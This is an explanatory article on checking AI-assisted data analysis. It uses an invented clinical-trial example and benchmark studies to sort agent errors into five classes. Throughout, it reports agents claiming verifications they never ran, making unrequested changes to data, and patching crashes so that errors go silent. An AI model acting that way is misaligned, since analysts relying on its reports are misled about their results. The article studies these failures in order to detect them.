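# Validating AI-assisted analysis: silent errors, announced errors and the checks that catch them

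## What happens in an AI-assisted analysis and where it can fail

AI-assisted analysis is data analysis in which an AI system writes or runs the queries, code or edits and a person relies on the result. In the simplest case, a person describes a table to a language model, gets back a few lines of Python or SQL, and runs them. Increasingly, the system is an agent, a language model that uses tools over several steps. It opens files, runs code, reads the output, revises the code and runs it again, then writes a message about what it did. The person who asked for the analysis may read only that message and glance at the resulting table.

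Some errors stop an AI-assisted analysis. If a file is missing and the program crashes, for example, everyone knows there is no result yet. Other errors leave a complete, tidy table with wrong numbers in it. Validation means checking whether a result that looks finished is also correct, which requires knowing what a run consists of and what each part leaves behind to inspect.

### An invented example

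The following trial is invented, and it serves as the example throughout. A study compares treatments for high blood pressure, and its data sit in two files. The first, visits.csv, covers 400 patients with three visits each, which makes 1,200 rows. The second, patients.csv, gives each patient's treatment arm (the group that received a given treatment) and whether the patient withdrew. It ought to have 400 rows and has 408, because someone entered eight patients twice. Twenty other patients withdrew. An analyst gives an agent this request:

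> Compute the mean change in blood pressure from visit 1 to visit 3 by treatment arm, excluding withdrawn patients. Write it to results/table2.csv and change nothing else.

The correct analysis uses 380 patients. The request does not mention the duplicates, and the analyst may not know about them. Suppose the agent computes one change per patient, joins those changes to patients.csv on the patient number and drops the withdrawn patients. The result has 388 rows because eight patients appear twice. The code runs without an exception, and the means are slightly wrong, perhaps by too little for anyone to notice.

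### From request to closing report

A survey of data agents by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, gives a compact formal picture of a run. The agent starts with a task and some data, takes an action a₁, receives an observation o₁, and leaves the data in a state D₁. It repeats this n times and then delivers an artifact R, such as a table or a report:

(a₁, o₁, D₁), (a₂, o₂, D₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ, Dₙ), R

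The observation shows only part of the data state, which causes many of the failures. An agent that prints the first five rows of patients.csv has not seen the other 403, and the duplicates may well be among them.

An AI-assisted analysis leaves behind a trace and an end state. The trace is the record of what the system did: commands, tool calls, their outputs and file changes. The end state is the files, tables and records as they stand after the work, inspected directly. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls them the "transcript" and the "outcome". A flight-booking agent may say at the end that it has booked the flight, but confirming that the reservation exists requires checking the database.

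| Stage | In the blood-pressure run | Evidence left behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | The analyst's two sentences | The text itself |
| Interpretation | "Change" means visit 3 minus visit 1 | A written plan, if the agent made one; otherwise only what the code implies |
| Choice of data | Opens visits.csv and patients.csv | Trace: paths, previews, row counts if printed |
| Code or queries | Join, filter, average | Trace: the code as the agent ran it |
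| Execution | Python runs the script | Trace: printed output, warnings, exceptions |
| Files written | results/table2.csv appears | End state: that file, and any other file that changed |
| Closing report | "Table 2 is ready" | The message, for comparison with the trace and the end state |

Interpretation leaves the least evidence of any step, because an agent can choose how to read a request without recording that there were alternatives. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that turning a sentence into code commits the agent to a source, a scope, a meaning for each field and a statistical definition. In a trial, for example, "change" can mean a difference or a percentage, and a patient's "arm" can mean the treatment assigned or the treatment taken.

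If the agent chooses the wrong data, every later step that depends on it is compromised, even if the code is correct. *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data agents, includes a case in which the agent's plan left out two required data sources, so it analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838. Faulty code can also produce wrong results without raising an error. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) describes a failure in which a text pattern meant to extract a book's year of publication matched part of its ISBN, which also consists of digits.

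The final report needs a separate check because a language model writes it rather than copying it from the log. The failures reported in *DSAEval* (2026), which tests agents on real-world data science problems, include final reports that the executed code does not support.

*CODA-BENCH* (2026) manually sorts 200 failed runs by two models on data-heavy tasks according to the cause of failure. For GPT-5.5, faulty analysis code accounted for 44.0% of failures, failure to find the relevant files for 33.0%, misreading the question or the data for 16.5%, and crashes, timeouts and dependency problems for only 6.5%. For the weaker Kimi-K2.6, the shares in the same order were 34.7%, 40.7%, 12.0% and 12.6%. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), which covers agents that convert neuroscience datasets for reuse, also reports few simple execution errors and many errors that looked plausible. Some of these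 were assumptions about the data that the agent never checked against the raw files.

These proportions do not carry over to every kind of analysis. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, agents mostly picked the right tables and columns but then planned or coded the computation badly, so data selection played a much smaller role than in *CODA-BENCH*. This is probably because the two benchmarks require different amounts of searching. On the complex tasks in *DSAEval*, which need custom preprocessing and specialised software, execution problems were the most frequent failure. Agents called functions that do not exist or used outdated libraries, and never reached the modelling step. For two small CSV files, the *CODA-BENCH* pattern, with few crashes, is likely the better guide.

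An error can also become visible long after it occurs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on general question-answering tasks, back to the earliest fault that led to each failure. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before a visible symptom was another 67% of the run. Someone who inspects only the last few steps will usually see the effects of the fault rather than the fault itself.

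### Who decides what

The best data on how people and AI divide the work come from software development. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read the transcripts, listed the meaningful decisions in each, and attributed every decision to the person or to Claude. The study distinguishes planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

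On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt, sometimes more than 100.

In the blood-pressure example, the analyst has chosen the outcome, the exclusion and the output path. How to join the files and whether to check for duplicates first are execution decisions, and on these averages the agent makes four out of five of those. By leaving the join to the agent, the analyst also left it to decide what to do about the eight duplicate patients, without consciously choosing to.

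How much Claude does unsupervised varies with who makes the decisions. It took about eight actions per turn when people made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions. People whom the model rated as experts at their task got about 12 actions per prompt, compared with about five for novices, so a long unsupervised stretch is not a sign of a careless user.

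These findings may not hold for data analysis. Writing, fixing and testing code made up 56% of the sessions, while analysis and prose together made up 13%, though data analysis and writing roughly doubled over the period, to about 20%. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, where nobody is present to make decisions during the run. It is poor evidence on whether the results were right, because Anthropic could not observe what happened to the work afterwards. Instead, it counted a session as a "verified success" when a model judged that the session had succeeded and the transcript held at least one hard signal, such as passing tests, a matching code commit or explicit approval from the user. An analyst could give that approval without noticing that a table counts eight patients twice.

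People can mostly judge only what they can see. In interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that their understanding of agent behaviour was uneven and largely limited to outputs, changes and reasoning traces. An error that appears in none of these, or only in parts nobody reads, will probably go undetected.

### Announced and silent errors

An announced error gives a signal the user can see and act on, such as an exception, a failed check or a plain statement that a step failed. A silent error gives no such signal, so the work looks complete. The numbers may be wrong, the table may have gone to the wrong folder, a step may never have run, the agent may have made a change nobody asked for, or the closing report may contain a claim that the trace contradicts.

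Seriousness is a different matter. In 2004 Avizienis et al., in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, distinguished signaled from unsignaled failures and graded the consequences of failure on a separate scale. A script that wipes visits.csv and then stops with an exception has produced an announced error and a disaster. A table with one decimal place where the analyst wanted two contains a silent error that may matter to no one. (The vocabulary has shifted since: for Avizienis et al. a "silent failure" is a system that delivers nothing at all, whereas for Zhou and colleagues it is chiefly an agent that finishes without an explicit error and delivers something incorrect or incomplete.)

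An error counts as announced only if a usable signal reaches a person, so evidence somewhere in the trace is not enough. Wang and colleagues report that in 72% of their failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A single instance of a language model annotated each run, so these percentages are approximate. A plain text search of the logs, which did not rely on a model's judgement, showed that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter at the model provider had cut off the agent in charge. The surrounding software then gave the user a final answer that no agent had produced, although the crash was recorded in the log.

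The same fault does more damage without a signal. *RITE* (2026) compares ten models under three matched conditions: a tool that works, a tool that fails silently, and the same failure made explicit. Task scores ranged from 0.716 to 0.827 with the working tool, from 0.277 to 0.403 under silent failure, and from 0.507 to 0.564 when the failure was explicit. Because the failure was the same in the last two conditions, the comparison isolates the value of the signal. The models were acting as e-commerce agents, and the signal went to the agent rather than to a person, so the sizes of the drops do not transfer to an analyst reading a table.

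Most failures in AI-assisted data analysis appear to be silent. Yan and colleagues audited 580 runs in which DS-STAR, an agent with built-in repeated verification, scored zero on tasks from three data-analysis benchmarks. In 405 of these failed runs (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking but incorrect result without reporting a failure. Those 405 runs represent 38% of all 1,054 tasks in the benchmarks, which are meant to be hard.

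### Checks and reference answers

A check is any procedure, human or automated, that can reveal an error. Reading the code is a check, and so is a line in the script that stops the run if a patient number occurs twice. A check turns a silent error into an announced one when it detects the error and someone reads the result. Avizienis et al. note that detecting mechanisms can fail either by signaling a failure that did not happen (a false alarm) or by giving no signal when one did.

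Many checks need something to compare the output against, such as a reference answer, which is a result known independently of the AI system. People who build tests for agents can create one. Anthropic advises them to write, for each task, a reference solution that passes every grader, which shows that an agent can solve the task and that the graders work. Most measured rates of silent error come from benchmarks because their builders can supply reference answers. The analyst with the blood-pressure data has no reference answer for the mean change in each arm, and probably asked for the table for that reason.

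The analyst may still have a reference answer for part of the result. If the trial's enrolment log lists 400 patients and 20 withdrawals, the analysis should include 380 patients, and a run that used 388 rows fails the comparison. A correct count doesn't show that the means are correct, because a script can use the right 380 patients and still calculate the change backwards by subtracting visit 3 from visit 1. The reference count also has to come from outside the run. If the analyst asks the agent how many patients there should be, and the agent counts the rows of its own joined table, it will answer 388 and the check will pass despite the error.

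## Five classes of error and how to tell them apart

Counting patients exposes the duplicates, but other errors need other checks. The errors fall into five classes, which are a working list rather than a published taxonomy. An analyst can assign an error to a class by asking five questions in order.

| | Question | Class if something is wrong | Definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Did the step run on all the data? | Silent non-execution | A requested step did not run, or ran on nothing or on only part of the data, without any signal |
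| 2 | Did it act on the intended target? | Wrong location | The step was sound but read from or wrote to the wrong file, folder, sheet, column, record or environment |
| 3 | Did anything else change? | Scope creep | The system changed data, files, methods or settings beyond the request |
| 4 | Is the result right? | Wrong output | The requested step ran on the intended target and produced an incorrect result |
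| 5 | Does the closing report match the records? | False success report | A statement about the work that the records contradict or do not support |

The analyst asks the questions about one requested step at a time, and the first bad answer determines the class of error. In the blood-pressure request, the steps are computing the change, excluding withdrawn patients, averaging by arm and writing the file. After finding an error, the analyst answers the remaining questions as if it were fixed, because the first error may mask a second.

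Questions 1 to 3 come first because an analyst can usually settle them from the trace and the end state. Question 4 is harder to settle without a reference answer, so it makes sense to rule out the other errors first. An error is wrong output if the step ran in full, on the right data, with nothing added, and the number is still wrong. Question 5 is about the agent's message rather than the analysis, so the analyst needs to ask it whatever the other answers were.

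### Boundary rules

Wrong location and wrong output are easy to confuse because both can put a wrong number into a table that looks fine. An error is wrong location if the agent used the wrong path, sheet, column, record or environment, such as opening visits_old.csv instead of visits.csv. It is wrong output if the agent used the wrong definition, filter, join or unit, such as opening visits.csv correctly but reading kilopascals as millimetres of mercury.

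Using the wrong column can be an error of either wrong location or wrong output. Suppose patients.csv had one column for the treatment assigned and another for the treatment taken. An agent that plans to group by assigned treatment but reads the other column has looked in the wrong place for the right data, so the error is wrong location. An agent that decides "arm" means the treatment taken has chosen the wrong definition, and its code correctly implements that definition, so the error is wrong output. The code looks the same in both cases, so nobody can tell them apart without a written plan. Checking which column the code used exposes the error either way, which makes the distinction less important.

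Silent non-execution and wrong location can also overlap when the agent misses some of the data it needed. The test is whether the agent used other data instead. The *DAComp* run that left out two required sources counts as silent non-execution. It would count as wrong location if the agent had read last year's copies of those sources.

Similarly, a filter that drops the wrong patients produces wrong output. If it drops nobody, perhaps because it looks for "yes" in a column that contains "Y", the error counts as silent non-execution, because the data are the same as if the filter had not run.

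A change is scope creep if the request doesn't cover it, such as removing outliers when nobody asked for that. Nobody mentioned duplicates either, but the request covers leaving the extra rows out of the calculation, because a mean over patients can't be right if eight patients count twice. Overwriting patients.csv with the cleaned rows is scope creep, because the analyst said to change nothing else.

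A false success report must contain a claim that can be checked against the records, such as "I checked the means with a second calculation." "Table 2 is ready" is too vague because it means little more than that a file exists. If such statements counted, nearly every silent error would come with a false success report, and the class would be useless.

Finally, an error in one step can make later results wrong. If the analyst next asks for a chart of table2.csv and the table is wrong, the chart will be wrong even if the charting code is perfect. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a test of data-analysis agents over long sessions, calls this a cascade error if the later step is sound in itself and correcting the earlier result would probably correct the later answer. The five classes apply to the step where the error began, so the wrong chart does not count as a second error.

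### The blood-pressure run, five ways

Each row of the next table is a separate run of the same request, with a single error in it.

| What the agent did | Count | First bad answer | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joined the files with the duplicates still in | 388 | Question 4 | Wrong output |
| Removed the duplicates but never applied the exclusion | 400 | Question 1 | Silent non-execution |
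| Did everything requested, and also dropped 12 outliers | 368 | Question 3 | Scope creep |
| Built the correct table and saved it in the wrong folder | 380 | Question 2 | Wrong location |
| Built the correct table and claimed a verification that it never ran | 380 | Question 5 | False success report |

Comparing the count with the enrolment log exposes the errors in the top three rows. It doesn't expose the errors in the other two, because the table is correct in those cases. To find them, the analyst has to check the results folder and search the trace for the verification the agent reported.

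Although the numbers are right, the untrue claim will probably lead the analyst to check less, and the next table may be wrong.

Real runs can combine these errors. An agent that skips the exclusion and then writes "withdrawn patients excluded" has produced both a silent non-execution and a false success report. Errors can also cancel in a count. If the agent keeps the eight duplicates but drops eight outliers who are not among the duplicated patients, the count is still the correct 380, and a check on the number of patients passes despite both errors. If it drops 12 such outliers instead, the count is 376 and the check fails.

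Some evidence on how many faults occur together comes from IT operations. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, used a list of 14 failure modes to label 310 runs in which agents tried to diagnose outages. Failed runs averaged 2.6 different modes with Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 with Kimi-K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. Some of those modes are bad habits rather than errors in the result, so the figures do not show that a failed data analysis contains three to five of the errors defined above. But they suggest that an analyst who finds one error should keep looking.

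An error of any class can be silent or announced. The 388 rows are an announced error if the script prints "expected 380, found 388" and the analyst sees it. The missing outliers are announced if the agent mentions them in its message, and the misplaced table is announced if the message gives the table's path and the analyst can see that it is wrong. Even a false success report can be announced, if the interface shows a failed test beside the claim that all tests passed. Silent non-execution is a special case only in name, since the same fault is announced when the step that fails to run produces an exception.

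### Other classifications

The list of 14 failure modes that Sebin and colleagues used is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) derived it from more than 150 traces of such systems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Its three groups are faults in the system's specification, breakdowns between agents, and poor verification. Several modes apply only to teams of agents, such as one agent withholding information from another, and none of the 14 is specifically about using the wrong file or folder.

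MAST also shows that categories can be hard to apply consistently. When three annotators applied its first draft to five traces, their agreement was very weak, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They rewrote, split and merged the definitions until kappa reached 0.88. Nobody has tested the five classes this way, and two analysts could well disagree about borderline cases.

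One MAST mode, incorrect verification, is close to a false success report. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compares how often it appears in failed and successful runs:

| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Bad verification is a strong sign of failure, but many runs that verify badly still reach the right result, like the last run in the blood-pressure table. Sebin and colleagues list bad verification among the fatal modes and, later in the same article, among the recoverable ones. These figures give some support to both classifications.

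Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, sort failures by how the conversation went. They used language models to label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, drawn from the public WildChat collection. This labeling identified failures in 63% of the conversations, and 79% of those failures were invisible, meaning that the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The invisible failures fall into eight types. The three most common are the walkaway, in which the user leaves with the problem unresolved; the silent mismatch, in which the AI gives a plausible answer to a question the user did not ask; and the confidence trap, in which the user accepts wrong information because it sounds certain. The others are the drift, the death spiral (the AI keeps repeating an answer despite corrections), the contradiction unravel, the partial recovery,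 and a leftover type called the mystery failure.

"Invisible" in that study describes the user's reaction, not whether the error was announced. If a user scrolls past a plain error message, the failure is invisible even though the error was announced. A silent error, such as a wrong figure in a clean table, is a visible failure if an expert spots it and complains. The 79% is partly due to the format, because 63% of the conversations had only one user turn, which left the user little opportunity to object. In conversations with more turns, the invisible share was 50%. The agreement figures for the labels compare two language models, so they do not show that people would have chosen the same labels.

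*LongDS-Bench* is much closer to the blood-pressure analyst's situation. It has 68 tasks made up of 2,225 successive requests, and the best of five models averaged 48.45% accuracy. Four of Xu and colleagues' seven error types could occur in any analysis: misunderstanding the statistics or the domain, planning badly, ignoring an instruction, and making a coding mistake. The other three come from long sessions: forgetting a rule from an earlier request, using the wrong earlier table or version, and the cascade error. A coding agent classified 3,207 wrong answers by type. People who labelled 200 cases without seeing its choices agreed with it on 81.5% of them (kappa 0.75).

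The three long-session types accounted for between 52% of failures (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi-K2.6), and cascades were the largest type. This is partly because the benchmark labels every wrong answer, so one bad table early in a session can produce a dozen cascade errors. The count is a fair measure of the damage, but it gives little indication of how many separate mistakes the agent made.

DAPLab at Columbia University built more than 15 applications with five coding agents and app-building tools, tested as of November 2025, and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. Although these are software failures, some of the examples apply directly to data analysis. In one, a case of wrong output, the agent misreads a discount rule. The shop takes 10% off any order above $40, but the agent takes 10% off each item above $40, so a customer who orders a $50 item and a $20 item pays $65 instead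 of $63. In another, a case of wrong location, the agent has to update a ticket but passes the database the wrong one of two identifiers. The remaining patterns cover screen layout, the app's internal state, outside services, security, repeated code, losing track of a growing codebase, and error handling that hides failures from the user.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) maps its list of failures to MAST and describes the mapping as "many-to-one and approximate", with some modes that have no counterpart. The same caution applies to the comparison below.

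| Class | MAST | WildChat types | LongDS-Bench | DAPLab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong output | Disobeying the task specification | Confidence trap, silent mismatch | Statistical or domain, planning and coding errors | Business logic |
| Wrong location | None | None | Wrong earlier table or version | Data management, codebase awareness |
| Silent non-execution | Premature termination, missing verification | None | Ignored instruction, forgotten rule | Outside services, error handling |
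| Scope creep | Task derailment | Drift | A temporary change that leaks into later steps | Codebase awareness |
| False success report | Incorrect verification | Confidence trap, in part | None | None |

The gaps mostly reflect the material studied. A chat transcript has no results folder, so the WildChat types don't include misplaced files. *LongDS-Bench* scores the agent's answers, not its account of its work, so a false claim alongside a correct answer wouldn't count as an error.

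### Sorting by cause or by what an inspection finds

The five classes describe what a person finds on inspecting the trace and the end state, whereas MAST and most of the *LongDS-Bench* types describe what went wrong inside the run. The classes are not quite symptoms, since all five can look like the same finished table on the screen.

The main argument for sorting errors by cause is that one defence can then cover many places. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, first sorted the silent failures of a personal-assistant agent by the job or file that failed, but discarded that scheme because the same mechanism kept turning up in unrelated jobs. A single scan of the whole codebase could deal with every instance of a mechanism such as a copied snippet of code that suppresses error messages. This is a convincing argument against sorting by place in the code, which is the scheme Wu rejected.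 The five classes are sorted by what an inspection finds, so the argument only partly applies to them.

Errors in the same class can need different repairs, so knowing only that the final answer was wrong isn't enough to choose one. Suppose the blood-pressure table comes back with 400 patients because the withdrawn ones weren't excluded. The agent may have left out the exclusion, looked for "yes" in a column of "Y", or written code that caught an exception and carried on. All three are silent non-execution, but a reminder in the next prompt would help only with the first. Sebin and colleagues likewise recommend different repairs for different models. They would require hard evidence from a tool before Gemini-3-Flash may finish, and use stopping rules outside the model for Kimi-K2. They report gains of up to about 15.6% from manual changes such as better prompts, and of up to 53% from structural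 changes such as an extra agent that keeps the others up to date.

Establishing the cause of an error takes a lot of work. The traces that Cemri and colleagues studied averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each annotator spent over 20 hours on them. The coding agent that labelled errors for *LongDS-Bench* had the reference answers and the reference code. It also had to judge intent, because that scheme defines a coding mistake as the right idea implemented with the wrong code. An analyst with one table to check doesn't have such traces, that much annotation time or any reference material.

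An error may also have more than one cause. Wu splits each incident into a trigger that set it off, an amplifier that spread it and a concealer that hid it. Two of the DAPLab patterns, outside services and error handling, have examples involving the same button in a journal app. In both, the user asks for a summary and the app fails to produce one. A programmer would want to know which pattern applied, but a user could discover either problem by checking whether the summary exists.

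Sorting errors by what an inspection finds is useful because the class of error determines which check to use. The check for silent non-execution is to count the rows before and after each step. For wrong location, it is to compare the paths and column names in the trace with the request. Comparing the files before and after the run will show unrequested changes to them, but finding an unrequested outlier filter that exists only in the code requires reading the code. Checking for wrong output requires a reference answer or an independent calculation. The check for a false success report is to look up each of its claims in the trace.

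This kind of classification may also stay useful for longer as models change. When Potts and Sudhof put 2,000 of the old WildChat questions to four newer models, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but the mix of failure types stayed much the same. This evidence is thin because the test used single questions with no follow-up, so failure types that need a longer conversation could hardly occur. Still, the three models in the IT-operations study failed in quite different ways internally, so a list of causes made for one model may fit the next one badly.

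When checking a single result, it is better to sort errors by what an inspection finds. Sorting by cause becomes worth the effort when the same class of error keeps coming back, or when many people rely on the same agent setup. The two can also be combined. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of coding agents, found 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs and labelled each one by type, the agent role that introduced it, the stage where it entered and its location in the code. An analyst can get most of the same benefit from one line in a log, such as "400 patients instead of 380; exclusion had no effect; filter looked for 'yes', column contains 'Y'."

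## Announced errors and what becomes of them

The filter that looked for "yes" in a column of "Y" raised no error. If the agent had misspelt the column's name instead, the script would have stopped with an exception and produced no misleading table. But an agent usually reads the exception message, changes the code and tries again, and the analyst may see only the last attempt.

### How an error announces itself

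| Signal | In the blood-pressure run | Limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exception | The script stops because patients.csv has no column with that name | The line that fails may not be the line at fault |
| Exit code | The program ends with a number other than zero, which by convention means failure | Gives little or no indication of the cause |
| Schema failure | A check finds that table2.csv has no column for treatment arm | Covers the form of the table, not its numbers |
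| Warning | Python reports that a column mixes text and numbers, and carries on | Easy to miss among other output |
| Refusal | The agent declines to open a file of health records | May cover only one step of several |
| Note of partial completion | "I left out 15 readings that I could not convert" | Exists only if the agent writes it |
| Clarifying question | "Does 'arm' mean the treatment assigned or the treatment taken?" | Exists only if the agent asks it |

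Exceptions, exit codes, schema failures and warnings come from software, so they can appear even when the model has misunderstood the task. They can also disappear, for instance if the code catches an exception and continues. Refusals, notes and questions depend on the model. Most of the software's signals go to the agent first, and the analyst sees them only if the interface displays them or the agent reports them.

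### The repair loop

In a repair loop, the system runs the code, passes any error message to the model and runs the revised code it returns. The loop repeats until the code works or it reaches a limit on attempts. This stopping rule is weak because "works" usually means only that the program ran and its output had the right format.

Suppose 15 of the visit 3 readings contain text, such as "142 (left arm)". The script tries to convert the column to numbers and stops with an exception. The agent adds an option that turns anything unreadable into a missing value, and the script now runs. The averages skip missing values, so they cover 365 patients instead of 380. The joined table still has 380 rows, so counting rows won't reveal the problem. The analyst would have to count the patients whose change could be calculated.

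That repair turned an announced error into a silent one. The error would not have become silent if the agent had extracted the 142 or mentioned the 15 missing readings in its message.

*Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a program that resumes after a crash gives the right result. The study used 265 runtime errors from 18 open-source projects, 62% of them from the Python data-analysis libraries pandas and NumPy. After each crash, an agent could inspect the program's variables and submit code to get it running again. The best setup, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6-Terra, got the program to finish in 38.1% of cases and to pass the relevant test in 28.7%, so about a quarter of the programs that finished gave a wrong result. With Healer, a system designed for such repairs, the same model got 29.4% to finish and 17.0%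 to pass. The errors came from software projects rather than analysis tasks, and the projects' tests exposed the bad repairs, whereas an analyst without tests would have seen only that the program finished.

Agents can also respond badly to an empty result, which is a weaker signal than an exception. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of live data services that agents use as tools, recorded 94 runs that ended with zero rows. In 11 of them the agent had retried with a different search value, but every retry failed because the agent was guessing at category names it had never seen. One model dropped the filter and received 42,619,384 unfiltered rows. The equivalent in the blood-pressure run would be to stop excluding withdrawn patients because the filter for them found nobody.

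### The Eurostat experiment

A repair loop gives the model an error message and another attempt. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) tested which of the two helps. The test had 30 questions about data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, such as the gap between female and male unemployment. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a Python program that fetched the data and printed an answer. Necula ran each question three times under each of four conditions, 360 runs in total, and finished on 2 September 2026.

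In the simplest condition, the model got the question, the name of the dataset and a description of the required output. The other three conditions added a metadata card with the dataset's dimensions, codes and units. Two of these also allowed up to three attempts if a safety checker rejected the program, the program crashed or its output had the wrong format. Necula included an error message with each retry in one of the two, and in the other sent the original request again without indicating that anything had failed.

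An answer counted as exactly correct if the program ran and the dataset, filters, result shape, values and unit were all correct. The reference answers came from copies of the data saved on 31 August, and an audit confirmed that the live data still matched them.

| Condition | Ran | Exactly correct | Silent errors among outputs that ran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 71 of 90 | 25 (27.8%) | 46 of 71 (64.8%) |
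| Metadata, one attempt | 69 of 90 | 46 (51.1%) | 23 of 69 (33.3%) |
| Metadata, up to three attempts, error messages | 90 of 90 | 69 (76.7%) | 21 of 90 (23.3%) |
| Metadata, up to three attempts, no messages | 87 of 90 | 69 (76.7%) | 18 of 87 (20.7%) |

Error messages did not clearly improve correctness over plain retries. Among retried runs, 14 of 20 (70%) reached an exact answer with messages, compared with 10 of 15 (67%) without them. The 95% interval for the overall difference runs from −12.2 to 13.3 percentage points, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible.

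The kind of failure may explain this. In the condition with metadata and one attempt, 15 of the 21 failures came from the safety checker, which rejected programs for importing Python's standard sys module. A new attempt may well omit the import by chance, so an error message about it adds little.

All 20 runs repaired using error messages ended in a program that ran, but six of those programs gave a wrong answer, so their announced errors had become silent ones. Plain retries produced three more such cases.

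Silent errors fell from 64.8% of the outputs that ran to 20.7%. The largest drop came with the metadata card, which cut the number of runs with wrong filters from 39 to 4. Retries could not correct silent errors, because a program that prints a well-formed wrong answer never triggers a retry. The rest of the decrease looks like chance. Excluding the retried runs, each of the two conditions with retries had 15 silent errors, against 23 in the one-attempt condition, although the model started from the same prompt in all three.

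The same subtraction reduces the estimated benefit of retrying. Necula attributes the rise in exact answers from 51.1% to 76.7%, or 23 more answers, to the extra attempts. But retried runs produced only 14 of those 23 when the model received error messages, and 10 when it did not. The others came from first attempts that happened to go better. Retrying therefore added about 11 to 16 percentage points rather than 25.6.

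The experiment tested one model on 30 questions, and the model did not have to find the right dataset. The error messages covered only crashes and formatting problems, not whether the statistics made sense. Each attempt was a single program, whereas an agent that can open the data between attempts may learn more from an exception.

### When the specification causes the error

Necula had first run the experiment a day earlier, without the plain-retry condition, and the model seemed much worse. With metadata and error messages, it scored 53.3%, 23.4 points below the later result. Both runs used the same model, questions and scoring program, but the description of the required output was incomplete in the first run.

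The scoring program required each country's code under the key "code" and units written out, as in "million euro", but neither requirement was in the description. The model often used the key "geo" and Eurostat's own unit code, CP_MEUR. These were reasonable choices, but the scoring program marked those answers wrong even when every figure was right. When Necula rescored the original answers with a rule that accepted the country code under any key, 74.4% were correct. So 19 of the 42 apparent errors in that condition were only formatting differences.

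They also affected the conclusion about whether retrying with error messages works better than a single attempt. The advantage of retrying was not statistically significant under the incomplete description (p = 0.22) but was under the complete one (p = 0.001). The size of the gap is less certain than its cause, because the two experiments ran on different days and only the later one randomised the order of the tasks.

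An analyst can create the same problem. If a script checks table2.csv for a column called mean_change, and the request never gave that name, a correct table with a different column name will fail. This false alarm can send the table into a repair loop, where the agent may break it. Before asking for a repair, the analyst should make sure the request stated everything the check requires, including column names, units and whether a fall in blood pressure should be negative.

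### Tools that return plausible wrong values

If a tool returns a wrong value in the right format, nothing triggers the repair loop. *RITE* compares silent and explicit tool failures in 167 cases. Each case replays the record of a real e-commerce workflow up to a chosen step, changes one value and lets the agent continue. In one, the changed value labelled an article about stocks as one about cats. The agent took this as evidence that the reader was interested in pets, treated the lack of finance videos in the reader's history as confirmation, and recommended cat food and litter.

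Agents identified a problem and acted on it in 21% to 34% of runs with a silent error, depending on the model, compared with 47% to 59% of runs with an explicit failure. Many agents that noticed a problem never went back to the tool that had supplied the value. These agents succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 66% for those that called the tool again.

Recovering the correct value didn't guarantee a correct answer either. One agent recovered the correct time window for a live stream, then replaced it with a ten-minute window of its own and chose the wrong comment. Three models also ran with an added step in which they were told to question every tool result before using it. They noticed more errors, but their success rates improved only modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8's did not improve at all.

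The test is easier than some real analyses because the agent could always get the correct value by calling the same tool again. An agent that rereads an outdated copy of patients.csv, by contrast, will get the same wrong values each time. The success rates are probably too low, though, because the language model that judged the answers was stricter than people were. In a sample of 100 runs, it accepted 69 answers, while a majority of human judges accepted 89.

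### Requests with more than one reading

An ambiguous request gives an agent the chance to raise a problem before it runs anything. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this, using 51 tasks that involve predicting one column of a table. They gave that column a neutral name, added a decoy column with the same distribution of values, and removed the wording that identified the right column. In a bike-rental task, for example, "predict count" became "predict value", and the table contained both val_1 and val_2. People and language models checked that more than one reading was plausible.

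The five models predicted the wrong quantity in 39% to 63% of runs. In the bike-rental task, Gemini 3 Flash guessed that the two columns were rentals by casual and registered users, and predicted their sum.

The working explicitly mentioned the ambiguity in 64% of Gemini 3 Flash runs and 30% of GPT-5.4 runs. But at most 4% of any model's final answers invited the user to correct the assumption. Calling all of these errors "silent" is slightly too strong, because between 12% and 75% of final answers, depending on the model, named the chosen target, and a careful reader could have caught the mistake there.

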